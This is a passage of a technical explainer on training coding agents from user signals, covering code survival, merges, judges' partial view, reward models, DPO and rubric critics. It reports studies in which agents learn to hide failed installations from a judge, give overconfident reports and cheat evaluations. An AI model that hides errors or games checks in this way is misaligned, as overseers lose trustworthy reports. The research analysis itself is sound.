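survival = (lines from the segment's commits that remain in the final merged change) / (all lines added or modified in those commits)

Suppose a segment has two commits, one of 80 lines and one of 20. If the final change keeps 60 lines of the larger commit and none of the smaller one, survival is (60 + 0)/(80 + 20) = 60%. Adding up the lines first gives the larger commit more weight. Averaging the two commits' separate rates, 75% and 0%, would give 37.5%.

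For training, Wang and colleagues also turned this fraction into a yes-or-no label and tried two rules for doing so. Under the strict rule, only a survival of exactly 1 counts as success, so the segment in the example is a failure. Under the rounded rule, 0.5 is enough, so the same segment is a success. The strict rule counts a segment as a failure even when a reviewer removes only one unnecessary comment. The rounded rule counts the example as a success even if the lost 20-line commit contained the part the user cared about most.

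Survival gives credit more precisely than a merge, but it still measures text, so if a developer renames a variable throughout a file, every line that contains it counts as lost even though the design is unchanged. The measurement also ends at the merge. If nobody noticed the restart problem before then, Run A's in-memory flag would get a perfect score, and Monday's complaints would not lower it.

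### Few segments get a label

Wang and colleagues started with 151,837 segments from 38,241 conversations. Only 5,349 segments, about 4%, got a survival label, and 9,750, about 6%, got a merge label. Outcome labels were therefore about as scarce as the star ratings from OpenHands users. Only the weaker implicit signals, approvals and follow-up messages, are plentiful.

The labelled segments are probably also unusual. A segment gets a survival label only if the researchers can link it to a resulting commit that belongs to a pull request. Developers who copy the agent's code into their own commits often leave no such link. Most segments in which the agent answered a question, investigated a bug or worked on a private experiment also get no label. A critic (a model that scores agent runs) trained only on these labels would learn mainly from users who let the agent handle git.

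### Whose sessions companies may use

The terms of each product also limit which signals its maker can learn from. GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) explains that since 24 April 2026, GitHub may train on the sessions of Copilot Free, Pro and Pro+ users who have not opted out. The data includes suggestions that users accepted or modified, and their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. GitHub does not train on the stored contents of private repositories, but it may use what passes through Copilot while someone works in one. The programme excludes Copilot Business, Copilot Enterprise and enterprise-owned repositories. heise online's *Only with opt-out* (2026) adds that it also excludes students and teachers who get Copilot Pro for free.

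GitHub had already trained a model on the interactions of Microsoft employees and reports that users then accepted more suggestions in several programming languages. The code may have been better, but acceptance would also rise if the model had learned to write suggestions that look right at a glance. GitHub's announcement gives no other measure that would distinguish between these explanations.

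*Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (Anthropic, 2025) lets people on the Free, Pro and Max plans choose whether Anthropic may train on their data, including their Claude Code sessions. Anthropic does not by default train on sessions from Team, Enterprise, API or government users. The exception is feedback they explicitly submit, such as a thumbs-down, which may also allow Anthropic to use the coding session. Anthropic may therefore receive some explicit feedback from companies, but usually no implicit signals.

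In Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, a setting called Privacy Mode determines whether a user's code can be used for training. When it is on, nobody trains on the user's code, and Cursor's *Privacy and data* states that it is on by default for teams. When it is off, Cursor may train its models on prompts, code and editor actions, according to a copy of its terms captured on 9 September 2026 by ConductAtlas, a website that archives company terms.

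All three sets of terms mostly leave out people who work under a company account. The remaining individual subscribers presumably include hobbyists, freelancers and some employees who use a personal plan at work. They may be the only people who review their code. If so, a merge in their projects often means only that the person who asked for the change was satisfied with it, and companies with strict code review contribute few of the merges that agents learn from.

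## Why long agent runs are hard to judge

When someone merges an agent's change or gives it five stars, the record doesn't show how much of the run they read. They may have had good reasons, or they may have missed an important fault. Faults are easy to miss because runs are long, judges see only part of them, judges may not know enough to recognise a problem, and the problem may cause no trouble until after the judgment. Each difficulty needs a different remedy. In the duplicate-email example, a judge could read all of run A and still prefer it.

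### Length

Wang and colleagues found that segments from real OpenHands users averaged 38,000 tokens, and a tenth exceeded 69,000. A token is about three quarters of an English word, so 38,000 tokens of ordinary prose would take roughly two hours to read. Much of a run is code and command output, which people skim in some places and read slowly in others.

The September 2026 release of SWE-chat contains about 2 million tool calls in roughly 18,000 sessions, an average of about 110 per session. Few users are likely to check that many steps one by one. Many runs are short, though. In the first release, Baumann and colleagues found that the median Claude Code turn, which corresponds to a segment, lasted less than a minute.

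The most telling fact about run A is that the agent edited the email code without reading the code that retries failed jobs. A judge can't find this omission by looking for a suspicious step. Run A's length doesn't hide the fault, since a judge could read the whole run in a few minutes and still never think about restarts. Length is more of a disadvantage for run B, whose agent read more code and asked a question, which gave the judge more to check.

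### What the judge doesn't see

Users usually see the final report and often the code changes. In SWE-chat, only about 16% of the agents' tool calls edit or write files. Most of the others read files, search, run commands or use git, and many of these leave no trace in the changed code.

Seeing the steps would help a judge compare the two email fixes. A judge who noticed that run A skipped the retry code would have a reason to ask how retries work, and could check whether run B's failing test was related to emails by reading its output. Without the steps, the judge has to rely on the agent's account, which can be wrong. In one SWE-chat session, the agent reported a successful fix and the user replied with a screenshot of the feature still broken.

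Automatic scoring has the same weakness if it checks only the result, because a cheat that produces the expected result looks like a solution until someone examines how the model got there. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026 METR put the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at more than 270 hours when it counted cheating attempts as successes and at 11.3 hours when it did not. It considered neither figure robust.

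### When the worse run looks better

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out mathematically what an agent learns from a judge who sees only part of its work. Let G be the value that the judge would give a run after seeing all of it. The judge sees less than that, so they form a belief about what probably happened and estimate the value from it:

G_obs = the average of G over everything that could have happened, weighted by how likely the judge thinks each possibility is, given what they saw

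The judge then chooses between runs according to the Bradley-Terry formula, with G_obs in place of the hidden scores. A reward model trained on enough of these choices learns G_obs, so reinforcement learning favours runs that look good to the judge.

If G_obs is higher than G, the difference is the run's overestimation error. If it is lower, the difference is the underestimation error. (In each case the other error is zero.) Lang and colleagues average these errors over all of an agent's runs and compare the trained agent with the agent that would be best by true value. They define two failures:

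- Deceptive inflation: the trained agent has a higher average overestimation error than the best agent, and a higher average G_obs. It looks better, and the judge overrates it more.
- Overjustification: the trained agent has a lower average underestimation error than the best agent, but also a lower average true value. The judge underrates it less, but its work is worth less.

Neither definition requires an intention to deceive. An agent that simply doesn't know about restarts can still show deceptive inflation.

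Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fix that survives restarts is worth 4 points to the developer, a fix that doesn't is worth 1, and an unwelcome question subtracts 1 point. Run A is then worth 1 and run B is worth 4 − 1 = 3. A trusting judge reads run A's confident report and thinks there is a 90% chance that the fix survives restarts, so they estimate the run's value at 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 1 = 3.7. Run B's report describes the database key clearly, and the judge correctly values the run at 3.

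| Judge | Run | True value | Judge's estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | A | 1 | 3.7 | Overestimated by 2.7 |
| Trusting | B | 3 | 3 | None |
| Sceptical | B | 3 | 1.5 | Underestimated by 1.5 |
| Sceptical | C | 2.5 | 2.5 | None |

The trusting judge rates run A 0.7 higher than run B, and so chooses run A about 67% of the time. If the judge could see everything, they would choose run A about 12% of the time. An agent that learns to work like run A instead of run B shows deceptive inflation, because the judge's estimate rises from 3 to 3.7 and the overestimation error rises from 0 to 2.7.

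The sceptical judge thinks run B's brief report has only a 50% chance of being right, and so values the run at 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 1 − 1 = 1.5. Run C makes the same change and asks the same question, but adds a long account of every command. The account convinces the judge but wastes some of their time, which lowers the run's value by half a point. An agent that learns to work like run C shows overjustification. The judge no longer underestimates its work, but the agent delivers 2.5 points of value instead of 3.

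Lang and colleagues proved that at least one of these failures must occur if the agent that looks best is not truly best and the truly best agent does not look best. The reason is visible in a simple identity:

average G_obs = average G + average overestimation error − average underestimation error

The trained agent has a higher average G_obs than the best agent but a lower average G, so its G must be overestimated more, underestimated less, or both. The problem also affects DPO.

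The researchers tested this in two small simulations in which an agent installs software and a simulated judge sees only the log. In one, the agent can discard error messages. If the judge isn't suspicious enough when the log doesn't mention a package, the agent learns to hide failed installations. In the other, a successful installation leaves no message. If the judge distrusts silence, the agent learns to produce long logs that the judge would prefer not to read.

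### What the result assumes about the judge

The proof assumes a single judge with fixed values, who estimates each run's expected value and then chooses between runs with Bradley-Terry noise. Real people are less consistent, and Lang and colleagues call this assumption optimistic. The proof also assumes that the judge always sees the same thing when shown the same run.

The judge is also assumed not to know the agent's habits. A judge who reasoned perfectly and knew exactly how often the agent produces fragile fixes would estimate its average performance correctly, and the problem would disappear. Users who have worked with one agent for months may have learned some of its habits, which would reduce the problem but not remove it.

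The theorem also assumes unlimited comparisons and training that reaches the optimum, so it doesn't show how much inflation a real training run would produce. Lang and colleagues leave out agents that tell the judge directly how the work went, as coding agents do in their final reports, so the email example fits their model only if the report counts as part of the result. Still, other researchers have found that training on human judgments can make wrong answers more convincing, which gives the concern some empirical support.

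Developers could correct for the judge's limited view if they knew what the judge believes when seeing each log. In four simulated tests, a reward model that accounted for those beliefs led to the best behaviour three times, while an ordinary reward model never did. But the researchers had written the simulated judge's beliefs themselves, and real judges' beliefs are hard to find out and vary from person to person.

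### Knowing what to look for

Seeing all of run A helps a judge only if they know how the shop's jobs behave after a restart. A developer who maintains the shop might therefore find the fault that a more experienced outsider could miss.

In *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution*, Liu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested how well developers recognise the better of two pieces of code when there is a right answer. In some pairs, tests had shown which program was correct. In others, a count of processor instructions had shown which was faster, or a security scanner which was safer. Three developers judged each pair, and the researchers used the majority's choice. They recruited 18 developers in all, nearly all with more than two years of programming experience.

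Each developer spent an average of 7.8 minutes on a pair, or 23.4 minutes for all three. They still failed to settle on the better code in 15.1% to 40.3% of cases, depending on the criterion. They did better on correctness, which they could partly check by running the code, than on efficiency and security, despite spending longer on those.

The experts' confidence was little help in spotting these mistakes. They never reported low confidence in a judgment on correctness, efficiency or security, so a company that discarded only low-confidence judgments would have kept every mistake.

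When the developers simply chose which code they would rather use, they often disagreed. The researchers started with 309 programming tasks and kept only the 145 pairs on which the three judges' preferences didn't conflict. Some of the excluded pairs may have been ties, since judges could skip a pair if both options seemed equally good.

These results are from 2024 and concern short programs rather than agent runs. Judges probably make more errors on agent runs, because they also have to understand the project and the agent's behaviour. But a run often includes test results, and the judge can ask the agent to explain a choice.

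### Faults that appear later

A developer who rates run A before the first restart has seen nothing go wrong. An expert might predict the duplicate emails, but other developers will notice the problem only after the emails are sent. Wang and colleagues mention late discovery of bugs as one reason user ratings are noisy.

Companies could ask for ratings a week later. By then the developer might have received complaints about run A, but only if a job had failed and restarted. The developer might also have forgotten how the agent worked, or a colleague might have changed the code. A late rating can therefore be more accurate about the result and less accurate about the steps.

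Security weaknesses can stay unnoticed for much longer, since the software works normally until somebody exploits them. Baumann and colleagues looked for them with Semgrep, a program that searches code for patterns associated with known weaknesses. They scanned each project before and after every commit and counted new findings in the files that the commit had changed. The September 2026 figures from SWE-chat are:

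| Who wrote the committed code | New findings per 1,000 added lines |
|---|---|
| Humans only | 0.12 |
| Humans and agents together | 0.15 |
| Agents, more than 99% of lines | 0.47 |

The rate of weaknesses in code written almost wholly by agents is 3.8 times the rate in human-only code (calculated from unrounded rates). Users had committed all of this code, so any review they did beforehand had not removed these weaknesses.

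The difference may have causes other than letting an agent write the code. Developers may leave everything to the agent more often in new projects, or in languages where Semgrep has more patterns to match. The commits written by agents also fixed more existing findings, which suggests that they dealt with more security-relevant code. The ratio also depends heavily on whose projects are in the sample. It was about nine in the April 2026 release, which covered 205 repositories instead of 707.

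A finding is also only a match with a pattern, and some matches are harmless. A third of the new findings came from one rule, which flags automated build scripts that refer to outside components by a version label. Someone could later point that label at different code. This is a real risk, but it is different from a flaw that lets strangers read customers' orders. To establish whether agents caused the new findings, researchers would have to randomly assign comparable tasks to people working with and without agents.

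### How far people's judgments can be trusted

In early 2025, METR tested how AI tools affected developers' speed. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 tasks from their own open-source projects, and METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer (METR, 2026). The developers believed that AI had made them 20% faster, according to an essay by Dubach (2026).

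The slowdown itself is probably out of date. METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first. Tasks took the returning developers an estimated 18% less time with AI, and the new recruits 4% less, but both confidence intervals include zero. METR considers these estimates unreliable and thinks the true speed-up is probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed held back tasks for the same reason. The time spent on a task was also hard to record when developers worked on something else while an agent was running.

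These updates revise the speed estimate but don't show that developers have become better at judging their own speed, and METR still warns that such self-reports can be quite unreliable. This is only indirect evidence about how well developers rate agents, because a developer could misjudge the time saved and still judge the code correctly. But someone who gives an agent four stars is probably judging partly by whether they felt helped, and in the first trial developers felt that the tools had sped them up when the tools had slowed them down.

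Agreement between judges is another test, since two people who reach opposite verdicts on a run can't both be right. Two SWE-chat researchers rated the success of 90 sessions from 0 to 100, after practising on ten others and settling their instructions. Their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.757, so they put the sessions in broadly the same order. They agreed less on the scores themselves. The intraclass correlation, which also takes into account how far apart the scores are, was 0.503. Only about half of the variation in scores reflected differences between sessions, and the rest came from the raters and chance. The closer agreement on order gives some support for asking judges to compare runs rather than give each one a star rating.

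The pair agreed more often on narrower questions. They classified 80 of 90 user messages the same way, as a correction, a rejection, a failure report or none of these. Classifying one message is presumably easier than judging a whole session. Other people might well agree less than these two, who had written the instructions together.

### Running the code and splitting the run

Running the code gives a judge evidence that doesn't depend on the agent's report. But Liu and colleagues point out that this can require particular hardware or exact versions of other software, and that some code is too incomplete to run at all. A successful trial can also give false confidence, since an ordinary test order works in both versions of the web shop. To expose the flaw in run A, the judge has to stop the program after it sends the email but before the job finishes, then restart it, and a judge who thinks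 of doing that has already found the weak point.

Dividing a conversation into segments gives the judge less to read at once and lets them react while they still remember the work. It also separates a good step from a later bad one. But a segment is easy to misjudge out of context. A judge who sees only run B's first segment, which contains a question and no fix, may mark it down even though the question led to the sturdier solution. For this reason, when Baumann and colleagues used a model to classify user messages for SWE-chat, they gave it the whole preceding conversation.

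Even a single segment can be too long for a model judge. Wang and colleagues' critic reads at most about 64,000 tokens, and more than a tenth of segments exceed that limit. The researchers cut the beginning of these segments to keep the most recent steps, so the critic scores them without seeing the opening, which may include the user's request. Neither research team tested whether people judge a segment more accurately than a whole run.

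### Critiques and rubrics

A model can also read the run first and point out possible faults to a human judge. OpenAI tried this in 2024 with CriticGPT, a model trained to write critiques of code. It found more bugs than paid human reviewers did, but also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with its critiques reported fewer imaginary bugs than the model did alone. A judge who doesn't know about restarts can learn about them from a critique, but still needs to know enough to tell a real warning from an invented one.

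More recently, Baumann and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 analyse whole sessions before scoring them. The analysis covered whether the agent met the user's goals, how the session ended, how efficiently the agent worked, how good the code seemed and whether the user had to struggle. The model's scores had an intraclass correlation of 0.60 with the human ratings, compared with 0.503 between the two people. The higher figure doesn't show that the model judges better than a person, because the researchers compared its scores with the two people's average rating, or with an agreed rating where they had differed widely, and both are steadier than one person's score.

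The model's instructions also introduce errors by telling it to give the ending a lot of weight, treat commits as a strong positive sign and look for signs that the user is satisfied. Run A could do well on all three before the first restart. The model reads the conversation but gets only a summary of the tool calls, so it could easily miss that the agent never read the retry code. The researchers used these analyses to label data and didn't test whether reading them improves a human judge's decisions.

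With a rubric, a judge looks for specific faults instead of forming an overall impression. Wang and colleagues' rubric has 24 items, 13 of which concern the agent's behaviour, such as ignoring instructions, analysing the code too little, skipping tests or taking risky actions without permission. They used language models to generate ideas about what separates good runs from bad ones, and human experts then merged, split and reworded these. OpenAI's o3 filled in the rubric, taking about 17 seconds per segment in a small timing test.

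In two sets of benchmark tasks, where tests decided success, runs that the rubric marked for an incomplete implementation, or for too little testing, debugging or analysis, succeeded 15 to 21 percentage points less often than runs not marked for that fault. In real use, where success was measured by merges and code survival, the differences were smaller and often not statistically significant. The rubric may be less accurate on real conversations, or these outcomes may be too noisy to show its accuracy.

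Run A would probably fail the item on code analysis, which would at least prompt a judge to reread the retry code. But the same item could count against a developer's favourite kind of run, a correct one-line fix to a simple problem that needed no investigation. None of the 24 items covers whether a fix still works after a restart. The shop's developer could add one, but would first have to know that restarts are a problem.

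## Turning preferences into a reward model

A judge who picks run B over run A records only which run was better. To train on that choice, developers have to assume what it expresses. Christiano and colleagues assumed that every step of a clip earns a hidden reward, and that people tend to prefer the clip with the higher total reward. Many developers still make this assumption, and it can fail when a good result follows from a bad decision.

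### Results or decisions

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the problem with two clips of a car. In one, the car speeds towards a brick wall but hasn't hit it yet. In the other, it escapes a crash with only a scrape. Most people would presumably prefer the second clip, but the first has the higher sum of rewards because the scrape is penalised and the crash hasn't happened.

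The researchers propose that people judge by regret, meaning how far each step falls short of the best step available at the time:

regret of a run = sum over its steps of (V − Q)

V is the total reward an ideal agent could expect from that point on. Q is the total it could expect if it took the step in question and acted ideally afterwards. The Bradley-Terry formula stays the same, except that the run with less regret is now more likely to be preferred.

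Regret and the sum of rewards give identical predictions for two finished runs with the same starting point, unless luck is involved. Comparisons of coding runs are usually between such runs, so the choice of formula matters most when luck affects the outcome.

An agent might have to add run B's new table to the web shop's live database. A careless agent changes the live database straight away. In this example, which uses invented numbers, that works 80% of the time (4 points) and damages customers' orders 20% of the time (−11 points), for an average of 1. A careful agent tries the change on a copy first. That takes longer, and 10% of the time the hosting service goes down and ends the run with nothing done (0 points). Otherwise the change works, so the average is 3.6. Yet a careless run that happens to work scores 4 points more than a careful run cut short by the outage.

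| What the judge goes by | Careless, lucky run | Careful, unlucky run | Chance of preferring the careless run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of rewards | 4 | 0 | 98% |
| Regret (lower is better) | 3.6 − 1 = 2.6 | 0 | 7% |

A test-based reward also favours the careless run here. Over thousands of attempts, though, the luck evens out, and a reward based on results will favour careful agents if it fully counts the harm from damaged orders. Comparisons may not reveal how large that harm is. Knox and colleagues give the example of a safe step worth 0 and a gamble with an even chance of winning 11 or losing 10. The gamble is worth taking, but wouldn't be if the prize were 9. In both cases, a judge who always prefers the better result ranks the win first, the safe step second and the loss last, so the comparisons can't show whether an agent should gamble.

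To find out which formula fits people better, Knox and colleagues taught paid participants to drive a delivery van around a grid, with all rewards stated in dollars, and asked them to compare short clips. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, they had 1,812 comparisons from 50 people. Regret fit these comparisons better than the sum of rewards, but neither formula predicted individual choices well. The average loss was 0.57 for regret, 0.62 for the sum of rewards and 0.69 for guessing, which means that regret typically gave the participant's actual choice a probability of about 57%, compared with about 54% for the sum of rewards and 50% for guessing.

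The experiment showed that people care about the situation in which a clip starts and ends, as in the car example. It didn't test luck, because the van always went where the driver steered it, so whether judges would forgive the careful agent for the outage is still an open question. The researchers suspect that people can judge either way, depending on their training and how the question is worded. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) found that training and wording could both shift people's choices towards a chosen formula, although wording had a significant effect only in some settings. A company that pays experts to compare runs could therefore tell them which standard to apply.

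Regret also assumes that judges recognise good decisions, so a judge who doesn't know about restarts would assign no regret to run A's flag.

### When developers assume the wrong formula

If people judge decisions but developers fit the sum-of-rewards formula, the reward model is often still useful. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) show in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* that the model learns roughly the negative of regret, which is 0 for the best available step and below 0 for any other. An agent that maximises the total of these scores will therefore choose the best steps.

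Adding the same amount to every step's score doesn't change which of two equal-length clips scores higher, so the comparisons don't determine that amount. It can matter, though, when the agent decides how long to continue. If the best steps score slightly above 0, an agent can collect a higher total by going round in circles and never finishing. If they score slightly below 0, it does better to stop early. In simulated grid tasks, Knox and colleagues compared agents that maximised the total score with agents that took the highest-scoring step each time. The two performed differently in 75 of 1,080 cases, and in 73 of those, whether the best steps scored above or below 0 correctly predicted which would do better.

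The 2023 paper also reinterprets how developers train chat models. They usually score each reply separately and ignore the rest of the conversation. This is hard to justify if the score is one part of a sum, but it makes more sense if the score measures the quality of a decision, which already includes what the decision is likely to lead to. The same applies to segments of a coding run. When run B's agent stops to ask about the database, it has produced no code, so that segment would score low on results but could score high as a decision.

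### DPO on pairs of whole runs

Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Building Coding Agents via Entropy-Enhanced Multi-Turn Preference Optimization*, apply DPO to complete coding runs. DPO scores an answer by how much more probable it has become under the new model than under the reference model. For a run, the logarithms of these ratios add up over the agent's steps:

score of a run = β × sum over the agent's steps of log(probability under the new model / probability under the reference model) + a term that depends only on the request

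Command outputs don't count toward the sum, because the computer produces them, not the model. Small changes add up over a long run. If training makes each of 100 steps 5% more probable, the sum is 100 × log 1.05, or about 4.9, which is about the same as making a single answer 130 times as probable.

Training raises the probability of every step in the preferred run and lowers the probability of every step in the other, except for identical steps at the start, where the two effects cancel. A pointless search in the preferred run therefore becomes more likely, as does the step that solved the problem. Over many pairs, useful steps should appear in preferred runs more often than pointless ones, but a single pair doesn't show which steps mattered.

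Yu and colleagues used an automatic check instead of human comparisons, though the formula would work with either. The check applies the tests to each run's final code, and a run that passes counts as preferred to one that fails. This is a common way to build preference data for coding agents, although the data contains no human preferences. In the email example, a check that required every test to pass would mark run A as preferred, and DPO would then make the agent less likely to read the retry code.

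Yu and colleagues' main concern is a different problem. Developers often have an agent attempt a task several times and submit the best attempt, which helps little if all the attempts are alike. Ordinary DPO preserves the reference model's habits. If two correct fixes are equally good but the reference model produces one four times as often, the ideal DPO-trained model will too. The researchers therefore add a bonus for variety, with strength λ. The ideal trained model then gives each run a probability proportional to:

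(probability under the reference model)^(β/(β + λ)) × exp(R/(β + λ))

With λ = β the exponent is one half, and the 4 to 1 ratio between the two fixes shrinks to 2 to 1. The researchers describe this as encouraging variety among correct solutions, but the formula has the same effect on two equally wrong ones. To remove the wrong ones, they rely on a selection stage that discards invalid changes, tests whether things that used to work still do, applies a learned score and finally considers the run's length. They report that their 30-billion-parameter model ranked first among open-weight models (those with publicly available parameters) on SWE-bench Lite, a set of bug-fixing tasks scored by tests.

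### Scoring a finished run

The reward model in *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) is a language model that is shown a finished run and the resulting code change and asked whether the agent resolved the request. The score is the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no", so it lies between 0 and 1.

The labels again came from tests that fail before a bug is fixed and should pass afterwards. Shum and colleagues collected more than 400,000 runs by Qwen and Claude models and kept about 100,000. They dropped every task that no attempt had solved, since its tests might be unfair. They hope that a model trained on enough varied examples will learn a general sense of correctness and make fewer mistakes than the tests it learned from. This may work for random errors in the tests, but it is harder for the model to correct for a gap that most test suites share,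 such as the lack of a restart test.

The reward model worked well for choosing between attempts. The researchers tested it on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 bug-fixing tasks that people have checked for fairness, with 32 attempts at each. Submitting the highest-scoring attempt raised Qwen3-Coder-Flash's success rate from 51.6% to 62.0% and the larger Qwen3-Coder-Max's from 67.0% to 74.6%. Part of the gain came from reading long runs in full. A version limited to 32,000 tokens could score only 12.5% of the runs, compared with 88.3% for one limited to 64,000.

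### Choosing one attempt and learning from all of them

Shum and colleagues found that two reward models were almost equally good at selection, with gains of 4.7 and 4.5 percentage points. Reinforcement learning went smoothly with the first but became unstable and collapsed with the second.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Two reward models score the same four attempts:

| Attempt | Passes the tests | Model X's score | Model Y's score |
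|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 2 | Yes | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 3 | No | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 4 | No | 0.1 | 0.7 |

Both models score attempt 1 highest, so they are equally useful for choosing the best attempt. But reinforcement learning uses all four scores. GSPO, the method in this study, compares each attempt's score with the average for its group. Model Y's average is 0.675, so training would discourage the correct attempt 2 and encourage the two failures.

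A standard measure of this difference is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen successful run scores higher than a randomly chosen failed one. Model X has an AUC of 1. Model Y puts two of the four pairs in the right order, so its AUC is 0.5, no better than guessing. The AUCs of Shum and colleagues' two reward models differed by 0.095.

The other measure they recommend is calibration. A reward model is well calibrated if about 90% of the runs it scores 0.9 succeed, about 20% of those it scores 0.2 succeed, and so on. The calibration error is the average gap between the mean score and the success rate across ten score bins, weighted by the number of runs in each bin. If 60 of 100 runs score 0.9 but only 60% of them succeed, and the other 40 score 0.2 and 20% of them succeed, the error is 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.18. The reward model that led to smooth training had about a third of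 the other's calibration error.

Calibration plausibly helps, because an inflated score on a failed run pushes training in the wrong direction. But perfect calibration isn't enough to give the same training updates, on average, as the true labels, contrary to the paper's theoretical argument. A model that gave every run the overall success rate would be perfectly calibrated, yet the agent would learn nothing from it. Some calibration errors are also harmless. If every score is 0.1 too high, GSPO removes the excess when it subtracts the group average.

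The experiment also doesn't isolate poor calibration as the cause of the training collapse. The better reward model learned from several agents and task sources, with two successful runs for every failed one, while the worse one learned from one outside agent and one task source, with four failed runs for every successful one. The worse model was worse at both ranking and calibration, and either could have caused the collapse.

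### Adding the score to the tests

Shum and colleagues then combined their finished reward model with test results:

- If the tests pass, the reward is 1 + score.
- If they fail, the reward is the score alone.
- If the agent never finishes, the reward is −0.5 + score.

Since the learned score lies between 0 and 1, a run that passes the tests never gets a lower reward than one that fails. The score only distinguishes between runs with the same test result. This is useful when all attempts at a task fail, because test results alone would then give the agent nothing to learn from. But a high score can't make up for a failed test. If run B's flaky date test counts as a failure, run B gets at most 1 and run A at least 1, however much run B's database key raises its score.

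The agent trained on the combined reward solved 54.8% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 51.8% for an agent trained on tests alone. Training on the learned score alone led to faster progress at first but weaker results later. The combined reward also led to scores 1.5 to 2.5 percentage points higher on four other benchmarks.

The 3-point difference is 15 tasks out of 500. If each result were an independent coin toss, two equally good agents would differ by 16 tasks or more about a third of the time. Real tasks vary in difficulty, which makes chance differences smaller, but a gap of 15 could still easily be luck. Results on the other benchmarks differ in the same direction, but they come from the same trained agents, so they can't rule out one lucky training run. The damage from a poor reward model is much clearer. An agent trained with a reward model that had learned from only 5,000 examples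 scored 15.0% on Terminal Bench, a set of command-line tasks, while the agent trained on tests alone scored 30.0%.

### Scoring each step

A score for the finished run doesn't show which steps contributed to it. Some reward models score every step instead. Wang and colleagues trace this approach to earlier research. The ideal score for a step is how much it changes what the agent can expect to achieve, which is Q − V in Knox and colleagues' terms.

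The labels can come from people who mark each step, from another model, or from tests. To get them from tests, developers restart the agent many times from just before and just after a step and count how often it succeeds. Suppose the agent fixes the bug in 60% of restarts from the point where it has read the shop's retry code, but in only 30% from the point where it has just decided to skip that code. The decision to skip it then scores −0.3. This method scores steps precisely but takes a lot of computing. With eight restarts after every step, a run of 100 steps requires 800 more runs. The method also requires an exact copy of the agent's environment at every step, which is hard to provide once the agent has contacted an outside service.

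Per-step scores are also where the bias described by Knox and colleagues could do the most harm, because a coding agent decides when to hand control back to the user. If it earns a little reward for every file it reads, it has an incentive to keep reading.

### Scoring with a rubric

Developers can also combine a model's answers to a rubric into a score. People usually help choose the criteria, but the model produces the labels. Someone also has to decide how much each criterion counts, and Wang and colleagues' data shows how difficult that is. When the agent had repeated the same failed action three or more times, the success rate was about 20 percentage points lower in benchmark tasks but 6 points higher in real use. Errors in managing files, risky actions without permission and unrequested additions were also associated with success rates 4 to 6 points higher in real use. All of these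 differences were statistically significant.

These faults are unlikely to have helped. They may be more common in large tasks that users were determined to finish, or users may have kept the code despite them. But a developer who took these correlations at face value would reward agents for risky actions, and one who subtracted a point for each fault would get a score that doesn't always match what users kept.

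Wang and colleagues avoided choosing the weights by hand. They trained their critic to predict the rubric's 24 features and the outcome at the same time. Besides the agent's faults, the features include nine about the user's reaction and two about technical failures, such as a network outage. The critic is a 4-billion-parameter language model with extra outputs for these predictions. In outline, its training minimises:

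error on the rubric features, for every segment + error on success, for segments with a known outcome

OpenAI's o3 labelled every segment against the rubric, so the critic could also learn from the roughly 96% of segments without a code survival label. Learning about loops and skipped tests may help it predict success, without anyone deciding in advance how much a loop should count. The critic's training data combines o3's rubric labels, users' decisions to keep or merge code, and test results from 4,238 benchmark runs.

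On new segments, the critic reproduced o3's rubric labels fairly well, with an average AUC of 0.78, but nobody had checked those labels against human judgments for this test. The critic takes about one second per segment, far less than o3, which makes it practical to score many attempts.

### What the critic can predict

Wang and colleagues tested whether each of several versions of the critic could predict what happened to real users' code. They also tested whether each version could choose a successful run from eight attempts at a SWE-bench Verified task, four by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and four by Claude Opus 4.5. For this second test, they used only the 148 tasks where at least one attempt had succeeded and at least one had failed, since the choice makes no difference on the others.

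| What the critic learned from | AUC on real outcomes | Success rate when choosing from eight |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark runs only | 0.48 (merges), 0.45 (survival) | 45.6% |
| Merges | 0.64 | 57.1% |
| Merges and rubric | 0.58 | 72.1% |
| Survival | 0.65 | 63.6% |
| Survival and rubric, all lines must survive | 0.69 | 73.8% |
| Survival and rubric, half must survive | 0.54 | 72.1% |
| Survival and rubric, exact fraction | 0.51 | 45.6% |
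| Random choice | 0.50 | 57.9% |

The critic trained only on benchmark runs was no better than guessing at predicting what real users would keep, with an AUC of 0.45 to 0.48. Whatever it had learned about passing tests didn't carry over to real use, so scores from a reward model trained only on test results may not reflect what users want.

Wang and colleagues conclude that code survival is a better training signal than merges, but the evidence is mixed. Without the rubric, the AUCs are almost equal at 0.65 and 0.64. With the rubric, survival scores higher, at 0.69 to 0.58, but only if a segment counts as a success when every line survived. The other two ways of using survival gave 0.54 and 0.51, both worse than merges. The merge and survival critics were also predicting different things, because the test measured each against its own kind of outcome. With about 1,100 survival labels in the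 test, chance can easily shift an AUC by 0.02, and probably by more, because many segments came from the same conversations.

The best critic's 73.8% is about 16 percentage points above random choice, too large a gap to be chance. Its 1.7-point lead over two other versions is a difference of two or three tasks, which means little. The gain over random choice is much smaller across all 500 tasks, because in most of them the attempts either all succeeded or all failed. In a separate set of results, which appears to cover all 500, the critic scored 77.8% and random choice scored 73.2%.

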